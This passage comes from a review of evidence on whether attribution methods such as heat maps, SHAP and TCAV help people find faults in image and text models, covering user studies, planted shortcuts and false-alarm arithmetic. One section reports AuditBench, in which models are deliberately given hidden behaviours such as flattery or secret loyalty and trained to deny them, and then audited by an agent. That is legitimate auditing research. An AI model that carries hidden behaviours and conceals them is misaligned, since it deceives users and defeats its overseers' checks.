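Guided backpropagation was best at highlighting a tag the model relied on, which fits the claim that instrumented methods give cleaner maps. But it highlighted the tag clearly whether or not the tag mattered much to the model, and it also produced the strongest false alarms and the highest cause-for-concern scores.

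The most worrying comparison is between the known-signal column and the last column. Both measure how closely a model's maps resemble a tag-only map, the first for a model that relies on the tag and the second for a model that doesn't. With Integrated Gradients on knee X-rays, the values are 0.47 and 0.41. With the plain gradient on dogs, the normal model's maps resembled the tag-only map more than the spurious model's did. An engineer who saw a highlighted tag on a knee X-ray would therefore learn little about whether the model relied on it.

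Some of these false alarms may be partly correct, because the researchers classified a model as normal if adding the tag rarely changed the predicted class. Such a model could still respond slightly to the tag, and an accurate map would then highlight the tag faintly. But the normal model's maps should resemble the ideal map much less than the spurious model's maps do, and often they didn't.

The cause-for-concern results are less damning than Adebayo and colleagues suggest. They interpret SSIM scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate. For the gradient-only methods, the scores for the tag range from 0.32 to 0.42, so nearly all count as weak. The maps of ordinary images therefore did differ between the spurious and normal models, which does not fit well with the conclusion that the methods give no indication of an unknown signal.

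However, the engineer has only one model and no normal version of it, so they can't compare the two maps. Two sound models trained from different starting points might also produce quite different maps, and the paper doesn't compare such models. So the cause-for-concern measure can show that a method is hopeless, as it nearly does for guided backpropagation, but a low score doesn't show that a person would notice anything.

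The blurred background was hard to detect even for someone who knew about it, with known-signal scores between 0.13 and 0.35 across all tasks and methods. A blur has no distinct shape for a map to outline, so a person would probably have trouble recognizing it even in a good map.

TCAV, a concept-based method, was less prone to false alarms, but the user has to think of the tag before TCAV can detect it. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them. When they tested only medical concepts, such as parts of the hand, the results for the spurious and normal models were not significantly different. ACE, a proposed remedy, cuts images into segments and treats them as candidate concepts. In the researchers' test, the tag came out as a separate segment in only 25% of the examples, and the stripes and blur were separated even less often.

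### What 200 people did with the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also ran an experiment with 200 people, who again rated dog classifiers from 1 to 5. They told one group about possible spurious signals and told the other nothing. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, influential training images or, as a control, only the predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Spurious model, not told | Spurious model, told |
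| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The researchers conclude that none of the explanations was effective for people who had not been told about spurious signals, which is true if an effective explanation must make people reject the model. But all three explanations lowered the median rating of the spurious model from 4 to 3, and the differences from the control group were statistically significant. This is a small success for a tool meant to raise suspicion. An engineer who moves from "probably ready" to "unsure" might run more tests, which would be the right response but was not an option on the rating scale.

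However, influential training images also lowered the rating of the normal model to 3, so they made people more cautious without helping them tell the models apart. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, the median rating was one point higher for the normal model than for the spurious one. This is weak evidence that the explanations helped, because people who knew about possible signals but saw no explanation gave the spurious model a median rating one point higher than the normal one.

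Telling people about possible signals helped only with TCAV, where the rating fell to 2. The rating for SmoothGrad stayed at 3, which is odd because the SSIM results suggest that SmoothGrad maps highlight a tag the model relies on. One possible reason is that the maps also highlight the tag for a normal model, so people who knew about it still could not tell whether it mattered. TCAV gives a score for a named concept, which is easier to act on.

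SmoothGrad did better in the 2020 study, where its median for the spurious model was 2. That study used entire backgrounds as the spurious signal, and most of its participants had experience with machine learning. In the later study, only 51 of the 200 participants were machine learning researchers or practitioners, and 52 had no familiarity with the subject. The results are therefore better evidence about people in general than about data scientists who debug models for a living. Kaur and colleagues' findings suggest that professionals would do only somewhat better.

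Other experiments that Adebayo and colleagues cite had similar results. Alqaraawi and others found that LRP maps improved people's understanding of an image classifier but helped them predict its output on new images only to a limited extent. Nguyen and others found attributions no more effective than showing people the most similar training images. Readable models don't fully solve the problem either. According to Kaur and colleagues, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others found that too much transparency can overload people with information, so that they follow a model even when it makes a mistake.

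### AI agents with interpretability tools

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent, instead of a person, search language models for planted faults. The faults were hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or being secretly loyal to a particular country.

The researchers planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. Some versions learned the behaviour from sample conversations and others from documents that described it. The researchers then trained every version not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. This gave 56 target models. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a relatively small model, which could chat with the target and usually had one additional tool. At the end of each session it made ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each combination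 of target and tool.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of sessions. The best additional tools used a helper model to write many varied prompts and returned all the target's answers, without examining the target's internals.

| Additional tool | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
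| Completing a reply that the agent started, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

Without the helper model, the same techniques were no better than chat. The benefit apparently came from trying many prompts, which the agent did not do well by itself.

Tools that read or altered the target's internal activity helped the agent on some targets but not others. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had learned from conversations, the rate was about 34% with or without them. On models with the stronger training, tools that helped on easier targets often made the agent do worse. Activation oracles, which describe the target's internal activity in ordinary language,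 were the most useful. Sparse autoencoders, which break that activity into simpler features, and the logit lens, which translates it into likely next words, helped little.

None of these tools is an attribution method, so the results are only indirect evidence about heat maps. But Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced accurate evidence when tested separately, yet did not help the agent. The agent used them too little, could not distinguish the useful output from noise, or failed to turn the evidence into the right guess. The experiments with people showed a similar problem in 2020, when Integrated Gradients maps scored well against the ideal map but did not lead people to rate the faulty model lower.

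Agents do have an advantage over the engineer, since they can look through thousands of outputs without getting tired. A stronger agent than Haiku 4.5 might also make better use of the internal tools. But the benchmark was easier than her task in one respect, because every target had a planted behaviour and the agent was told to find it. The success rates therefore don't show how often the same agent would report a fault in a sound model.

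## What evidence would show reliability in deployment

An AI agent that finds half of all planted faults may still be of little use if it reports faults in sound models too, and the same goes for a person with a heat map. To find out whether an attribution method is reliable, researchers need a claim that an experiment could refute. For the engineer with the knee X-rays, the claim might be that data scientists who could not write Integrated Gradients themselves, using a named version of Captum:

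- detect at least 80% of the ResNet classifiers that rely on a visible mark
- wrongly report such a fault in at most 5% of sound classifiers
- do better than similar people who see only the images and predictions

Evidence of reliability needs to include how often practitioners detect faulty models and how often they wrongly reject sound ones, because a tester who rejects every model detects every fault. It also needs to compare practitioners who see explanations with those who don't, because people can notice some faults without an explanation.

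The evidence also has to specify the class of fault, because success with one class does not carry over to another. In the 2020 experiments by Adebayo and colleagues, heat maps were much better at revealing a spurious background than wrong labels.

### What an alarm is worth

Suppose a company reviews 2,000 models, 100 of which (5%) are faulty, and its testers detect 80% of the faults. The value of an alarm depends heavily on the false-alarm rate.

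| | 30% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faulty models flagged | 80 | 80 |
| Sound models flagged | 570 | 95 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 12% | 46% |
| Faulty models missed | 20 | 20 |

At the higher rate, testers who rejected every model that raised an alarm would reject 570 sound models along with 80 faulty ones. Even this poor tool could save work if they used alarms to decide which models to test further. They would investigate about 8 models for each fault they confirmed, compared with 20 if they investigated every model. This requires a good follow-up test, such as covering the hospital tag, and 20 faulty models would still get through.

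Experiments can make a tool look better than this because they often contain a much larger share of faulty models. If half the models were faulty, 73% of the worse tool's alarms would be real. Researchers should therefore report the two rates separately, so that each organization can apply its own estimate of how common faults are. Few organizations can estimate this accurately, and the estimate matters a lot. If 1% of models were faulty, only 14% of alarms would be real even with the better tool.

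### Five kinds of evidence

The table lists the kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it can show | Tier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code checked on models with known answers | the software computes the method correctly | functionally grounded |
| Planted faults, alongside clean models | attributions reveal the fault and stay quiet without it | functionally grounded |
| Simulated users | the explanations contain enough information to identify the fault | functionally grounded |
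| Blinded trials with a control group | people detect more faults with explanations than without | human-grounded or application-grounded |
| Records from deployment | people detect faults that nobody planted | application-grounded |

The tiers come from a 2017 paper by Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim. As Moshkovitz and colleagues summarize them, functionally grounded evaluation involves no people, human-grounded evaluation has laypeople do a simplified task, and application-grounded evaluation has experts do the real task. A higher tier is more realistic, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone knows the correct answer. For example, researchers who interview radiologists about their heat maps study experts and real work, but they don't learn how many faults the radiologists missed.

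### Code checked on known answers

*XAI-Units* (2025) provides a free Python package for this first stage. It pairs artificial datasets with small networks whose weights the developers set by hand, so they know how each network reaches its output. Each pair isolates one kind of behaviour, and the package compares an attribution method's scores with the correct ones. Users can add their own methods.

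A good test network has one feature and one layer of each type that the real network uses. A linear model, such as the earlier one with two investments, has an undisputed answer but would not reveal the error in the DNA example, where the software treated a nonlinear layer as linear. With a single feature, completeness fixes the answer, so nobody has to decide how to divide the credit. For the squaring layer discussed earlier, the answer must be 4, and a library that returns 8 has a bug. A practitioner could run such tests if the library's developers supplied them.

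Comparing independently written implementations of a method also helps. Sarpong and Commey warn that an axiom may hold for a method's standard formula but not for every implementation.

A library that passes all these tests could still produce attributions that don't help with a real network. *XAI-Units* acknowledges that results on handcrafted networks may not carry over, and does not claim to rank the methods definitively.

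### Planted faults in text classifiers

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted faults in networks that learn from real text. They use "shortcut" for a rule that a model learns from its training data but that would fail on slightly different data. Their procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a type of shortcut, such as a single word that determines the label.
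2. Add texts to a real dataset that contain the shortcut and have the label it dictates. Also make a test set in which every text contains the shortcut.
3. Train one model on the mixed data and another of the same design on the original data, and check that they do about equally well on the original test set.
4. Check that the first model uses the shortcut and that nothing else in the new test set predicts the label.
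5. Rank the words in each text by their attributions.
6. Measure how close the shortcut words are to the top of the ranking.

Researchers used invented words to make three types of shortcut. In the first, one word determined the label. In the second, that word counted only if a second invented word was also present. In the third, the order of two words determined the label. The last two types resemble a known fault in film-review classifiers, which learned to rely on phrases like "3 out of 10", where the 3 means little without the rest of the phrase.

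Step 4 makes the results credible. Models trained on the mixed data scored at least 99.7% on the shortcut test set, while models trained on the original data scored 50%, the same as guessing. The shortcut was therefore the only useful information in that test set, and the models trained on the mixed data used it. On the original test sets, the planted shortcuts lowered accuracy by 0.6 percentage points or less on average, so an ordinary accuracy test would hardly have revealed them.

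The researchers used three datasets and two types of network, an LSTM and an early transformer called BERT. Their main measure, precision, is the share of shortcut words that appear at the top of the ranking. For a two-word shortcut, a method that puts only one of the words in the top two scores 0.5. The table gives the lowest and highest precision across the nine combinations of dataset and shortcut.

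| Method | LSTM | BERT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient, by length | 0.37–1.00 | 0.87–1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 0.35–1.00 | 0.29–0.59 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.67–1.00 | 0.29–0.59 |
| Integrated Gradients, unknown-word or mask baseline | 0.71–1.00 | 0.47–0.99 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 0.66–1.00 | 0.59–1.00 |

No method was best everywhere. The plain gradient was excellent on BERT, but on the LSTM its precision was close to 0.5 for every two-word shortcut. For the word-order shortcut in toxic comments, a developer would have had to read an average of about 13 words down the LSTM's ranking to see both words. Gradient times input found every one-word shortcut in the LSTM, but its precision fell to 0.35 on long film reviews when the shortcut needed a second word, so someone who had tested it only on one-word shortcuts would have trusted it too much.

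Small settings also made a large difference. These networks represent each word as a list of numbers, so the gradient gives a list of slopes for each word, which the software must combine into one score. If the slopes are 3 and −3, their average is 0, but their length (the square root of the sum of their squares) is about 4.2. On BERT, scoring words by the average slope gave a precision of only 0.34 to 0.46. According to Bastings and colleagues, Pezeshkpour and others had followed earlier papers in using averages, and found one-word shortcuts in film reviews only 12–13% of the time. Practitioners could just as easily accept a bad setting from a software library.

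For Integrated Gradients, the baseline mattered much more than the number of steps. Increasing the steps from 100 to 1,000 made little difference in most cases, so adding steps would rarely have helped a practitioner fix a poor result.

This is strong evidence against assuming that a method works on one architecture because it works on another. The exact figures are less certain, because the researchers trained each of the 18 faulty models only once, and all of them sorted English text into two classes. The precision figures also come only from models that use the shortcut, so they don't include a false-alarm rate. Researchers could measure one by adding the invented words to the inputs of the models trained on the original data and checking whether the explanations ranked those words highest. Adebayo and colleagues made this kind of comparison for images in 2022, with the discouraging results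 described earlier.

Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks*, tested more directly for false alarms, using language models that write and summarize code. They added irrelevant material to prompts and confirmed that the output stayed the same. Their method, FeatureSHAP, correctly gave this material very low scores. However, such a test can be unfair to Shapley-based methods if the added material isn't really irrelevant. For example, if a prompt states the same requirement twice, deleting either copy may not change the output, but Shapley values would rightly divide the credit between them.

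### How many planted faults are enough

Suppose testers find all of 60 planted faults. If their true miss rate were 5%, the chance of such a perfect result would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. The upper 95% bound on the miss rate is the value of p for which

(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05

This gives p ≈ 4.9%, so a perfect record in 60 attempts still allows for missing almost one fault in 20. To bring the bound below 1%, testers would have to find 299 faults without a miss. The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. To support the claim that the false-alarm rate is at most 5%, testers would have to review at least 59 sound models without a false alarm, or 93 with only one.

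These numbers refer to separate models. Testing a method on 60 X-rays with the same faulty model does not provide 60 independent tests, because a method that reveals the tag in one image will probably reveal it in the others.

The bound also applies only to faults like the planted ones. Suppose testers detect 95% of hospital tags but only 10% of blurred backgrounds. Their overall detection rate is 86.5% if tags make up nine tenths of the planted faults, and 52.5% if tags make up half. Nobody knows the mix among unknown faults, so planting more faults cannot establish the overall detection rate for them.

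Researchers also tend to plant faults that are easy to create and verify. The text shortcuts completely determined the label, whereas in the pneumonia data the hospital only made one diagnosis more likely. Bastings and colleagues chose shortcuts made of words partly because attribution methods score words. They doubt that a person could recognize even a simple grammatical rule from a dozen highlighted words.

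A separate team could plant types of fault that the testers have not seen, including weak faults and faults found in earlier products. This would be a fairer test of whether testers can find unknown faults, though the team could still only plant faults that somebody had thought of.

### Simulated users

Trials with people are expensive, so it helps to rule out unhelpful explanations first. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, did this by training a machine learning model to stand in for the user. The simulated user receives what a person would, such as predictions and SHAP scores, along with the correct answers for some training cases. The researchers then measure its accuracy on new cases. If the simulated user can't learn to find the fault from a thousand examples, the explanations probably lack the necessary information or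 don't present it in a usable form.

One of their tests recreated the missing-values fault from the study by Kaur and colleagues, which set age to 38 for 10% of high earners. They drew many samples from the data, put the fault into some of them and trained a model on each. The simulated user had to determine whether a model had been trained on faulty data. They gave the same task to 80 workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, with 20 for each type of material. The workers practised on 15 cases with feedback, then judged another 15 without it.

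| Material | Simulated user | People |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SHAP scores | 100% | 67.4% |
| Generalized additive model | 100% | 64.4% |
| LIME scores | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| Predictions only | 67.3% | 40.7% |

The simulation ranked the materials in nearly the same order as the people did. SHAP and the additive model were each significantly better than LIME and than predictions alone, so a researcher using the simulation to choose candidates for a trial would have chosen the right ones. But the simulation predicted people's accuracy poorly. With SHAP, the workers were wrong about a third of the time on a task that the simulated user did perfectly. Chen and colleagues warn against treating the simulated user's accuracy as a measure of usefulness to people.

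The 27-point lead of SHAP over predictions alone also somewhat overstates its benefit, because the control group did worse than a coin toss, over which SHAP's lead is 17 points. The workers had also practised on this fault, so the result shows that SHAP can help people find a fault they have learned to recognize, but not that they would notice an unfamiliar one.

Accuracy alone is not enough to judge how useful the alarms would be. If half the models were faulty, an accuracy of 67.5% could mean flagging 90% of faulty models and 55% of sound ones, or 50% of faulty models and 15% of sound ones. In a company where 5% of models are faulty, 8% of alarms would be real in the first case and 15% in the second.

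In another test, people had to say whether increasing a feature would raise the model's output. Kumar and colleagues had criticized the use of Shapley values to answer this question. LIME users scored 69.4%, SHAP users 41.4% and people without explanations 48.6%. SHAP had been the best method for finding missing values, where LIME had helped little, so calling either method "reliable" without naming the task would be misleading.

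In the simulations, accuracy also depended on the number of explanations. With SHAP scores for one person in the data, the simulated user detected the missing-values fault with 63.2% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 84% with scores for 10 people and 99.8% with scores for 100. A developer who looks at explanations one at a time may not be able to see a fault like this, even if she reads each one carefully.

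### Trials with people

The next stage is a trial in which researchers randomly assign people to work with or without attributions. Both groups should see the same inputs and predictions, and nobody should tell them which models are faulty. Adebayo and colleagues came close to this in 2022, but they asked only how ready each model was for deployment. For debugging, it would be better to ask participants to name the fault and let them test their suspicion, for example by covering part of an image.

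Such trials need more people than most have had. If 40% of people find a fault without attributions and 60% find it with them, and each person judges one model, a trial needs about 95 people per group to detect the difference (two-sided test at the 5% level, 80% power). Chen and colleagues had 20 per group, although each person judged 15 cases, which partly makes up for the small number.

The participants and the task should also match the claim. A study with Mechanical Turk workers and pictures of dogs provides human-grounded evidence, which is useful for comparing explanations. The engineer's claim is about data scientists and medical images, so testing it requires a trial with data scientists and X-rays, and probably a radiologist to judge which highlighted regions make medical sense.

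User studies of any sort are rare. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences. About 56% claimed to test faithfulness, but only 11% included a user study. These percentages are approximate, since the researchers agreed with 88% of the 25 model answers they checked by hand. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) found an even lower share, 0.7%, across the past decade's literature. The two counts differ in what they cover, but neither is limited to debugging, so studies in which people look for faults must be rarer still.

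Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest a less demanding approach, which is to use existing trials to check whether an automated measure, such as stability, predicts how well people do at a particular task. If it does, researchers could use the measure to screen later methods for that task. The comparison by Chen and colleagues is a small example. Until someone has made such a comparison, it is only a hypothesis that a method with a high score for stability or faithfulness is useful.

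Even a good trial leaves some doubt about deployment. Participants know they are looking for faults, and they may meet one every few minutes. A reviewer at work has deadlines and may go months without seeing a faulty model, so she may pay less attention.

### Records from deployment

The strongest evidence would be a record of how attributions perform in ordinary work. Each time a reviewer suspects a fault, she would write down the suspicion, then change the data or the model to test it. For example, if she suspects that a model relies on a tag in hospital images, she could cover the tag and check whether the predicted risk changes, or ask the supplier to retrain the model on images without tags. Better performance at other hospitals after retraining would further confirm the suspicion.

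Such a record would show what share of alarms are real, but not how many faults the reviewers miss. To estimate that, the organization would also have to investigate a random sample of the models that raised no alarm. In the earlier example with 5% false alarms, 1,825 models raise no alarm, and 20 of them are faulty. Thoroughly investigating 100 of the 1,825 would turn up about one faulty model on average, too few for a precise estimate. Deployment records are therefore best for measuring false alarms, while planted faults are still the practical way to estimate misses.

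The organization would also need to compare its results with those of teams that do not use attributions, because testing a model at a new hospital might reveal the same faults without heat maps.

### When an update voids earlier evidence

Evidence about a method can go out of date when the model, the software or the people change. For example, a team might have validated gradient times input on its LSTM, where the method found every one-word shortcut. If the team then switched to BERT, the method's precision on the same shortcuts would have been only 0.29 to 0.59.

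| Change | What to repeat |
| --- | --- |
| New library version or default settings | known-answer tests, and a comparison of old and new attributions on stored inputs |
| Same architecture retrained on new data | the search for faults in this model |
| New architecture | known-answer tests for its layers, tests with planted faults, and probably a trial with people |
| New plots or interface | a trial with people |
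| Users with different training | a trial with people |

Most library updates should need only the check in the first row. If the old and new attributions match apart from rounding on a varied set of inputs, repeating a trial is unnecessary. If they differ, someone has to find out which version was right, because the old one may have had a bug, as SHAP did for some tree models.

After a ResNet is retrained on similar data, an earlier trial of the explanation method on other ResNets may still be good evidence that the method works on ResNets. But the retrained model may have learned a new shortcut, so finding none in last year's model is not evidence that this year's model has none.

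### How organizations check explanations now

Organizations seem to do much less than this, though the evidence comes from small surveys and interviews, which cannot represent the whole industry. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt and others, 2020) as part of the evidence that post hoc tools had limited influence on developers, domain experts and decision-makers. In the same year, Hong and colleagues reported that practitioners treated interpretability partly as a way to build trust between coworkers, who compared their own understanding of the problem with the model's behaviour. Such discussions can raise good questions, but the people in them can agree about a model and still be wrong.

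The survey of 34 researchers and practitioners by Moshkovitz and colleagues shows how people check explanations today. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

| How they evaluated explanations | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Compared them with expert knowledge | 44.1% |
| Ran sanity checks | 38.2% |
| Used quantitative measures | 35.3% |
| Did not evaluate faithfulness, or assumed it | 23.5% |
| Ran a user study | 11.8% |

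The most popular check, asking an expert whether the heat maps look sensible, is risky for debugging. If a model relies on the hospital tag, a faithful heat map highlights the tag, and a radiologist will say that this makes no medical sense. A team that picks the method whose maps look most sensible to the radiologist could therefore reject the method that reveals the fault. Expert knowledge is valuable for judging the model once there is other evidence that the map is faithful.

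Many respondents also had trouble acting on the explanations, and 38.2% had difficulty fitting them into their work. The 37 professionals surveyed by Vitale and colleagues said FeatureSHAP's explanations helped them make decisions about generated code. But that survey recorded their opinions and did not measure whether they caught more errors.

Two checklists from 2026 could improve what researchers report. Both are proposals, not established standards. The ten items from Sarpong and Commey fall into three groups:

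- the question: the model and output, the features and how the plots display them, and the baseline
- the method: how it represents missing features, its path or sampling, the axioms it satisfies and its approximation error
- the evidence: a randomization test, measures of faithfulness and stability, and known ways the method can fail

One of the checklist's worked examples applies Integrated Gradients to a ResNet-50, the engineer's architecture. It specifies a blurred baseline, 200 steps, an integration error below 1% and a passed randomization test. Another researcher could reproduce the attributions from these details if the software behaved the same way, but the checklist does not include the library version. It also does not include a trial with users, so an author could complete all ten items without knowing whether anyone had ever used the method to find a fault.

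The five-point checklist from Moshkovitz and colleagues partly fills this gap. It covers a clear definition, claims that an experiment could refute, faithfulness, a real application, and testing with users in the intended setting. It does not specify a control group, a detection rate or a false-alarm rate. An engineer whose supplier offers a completed checklist should still ask whether there was a control group, what the two rates were, and how many faulty and sound models were used to measure them.
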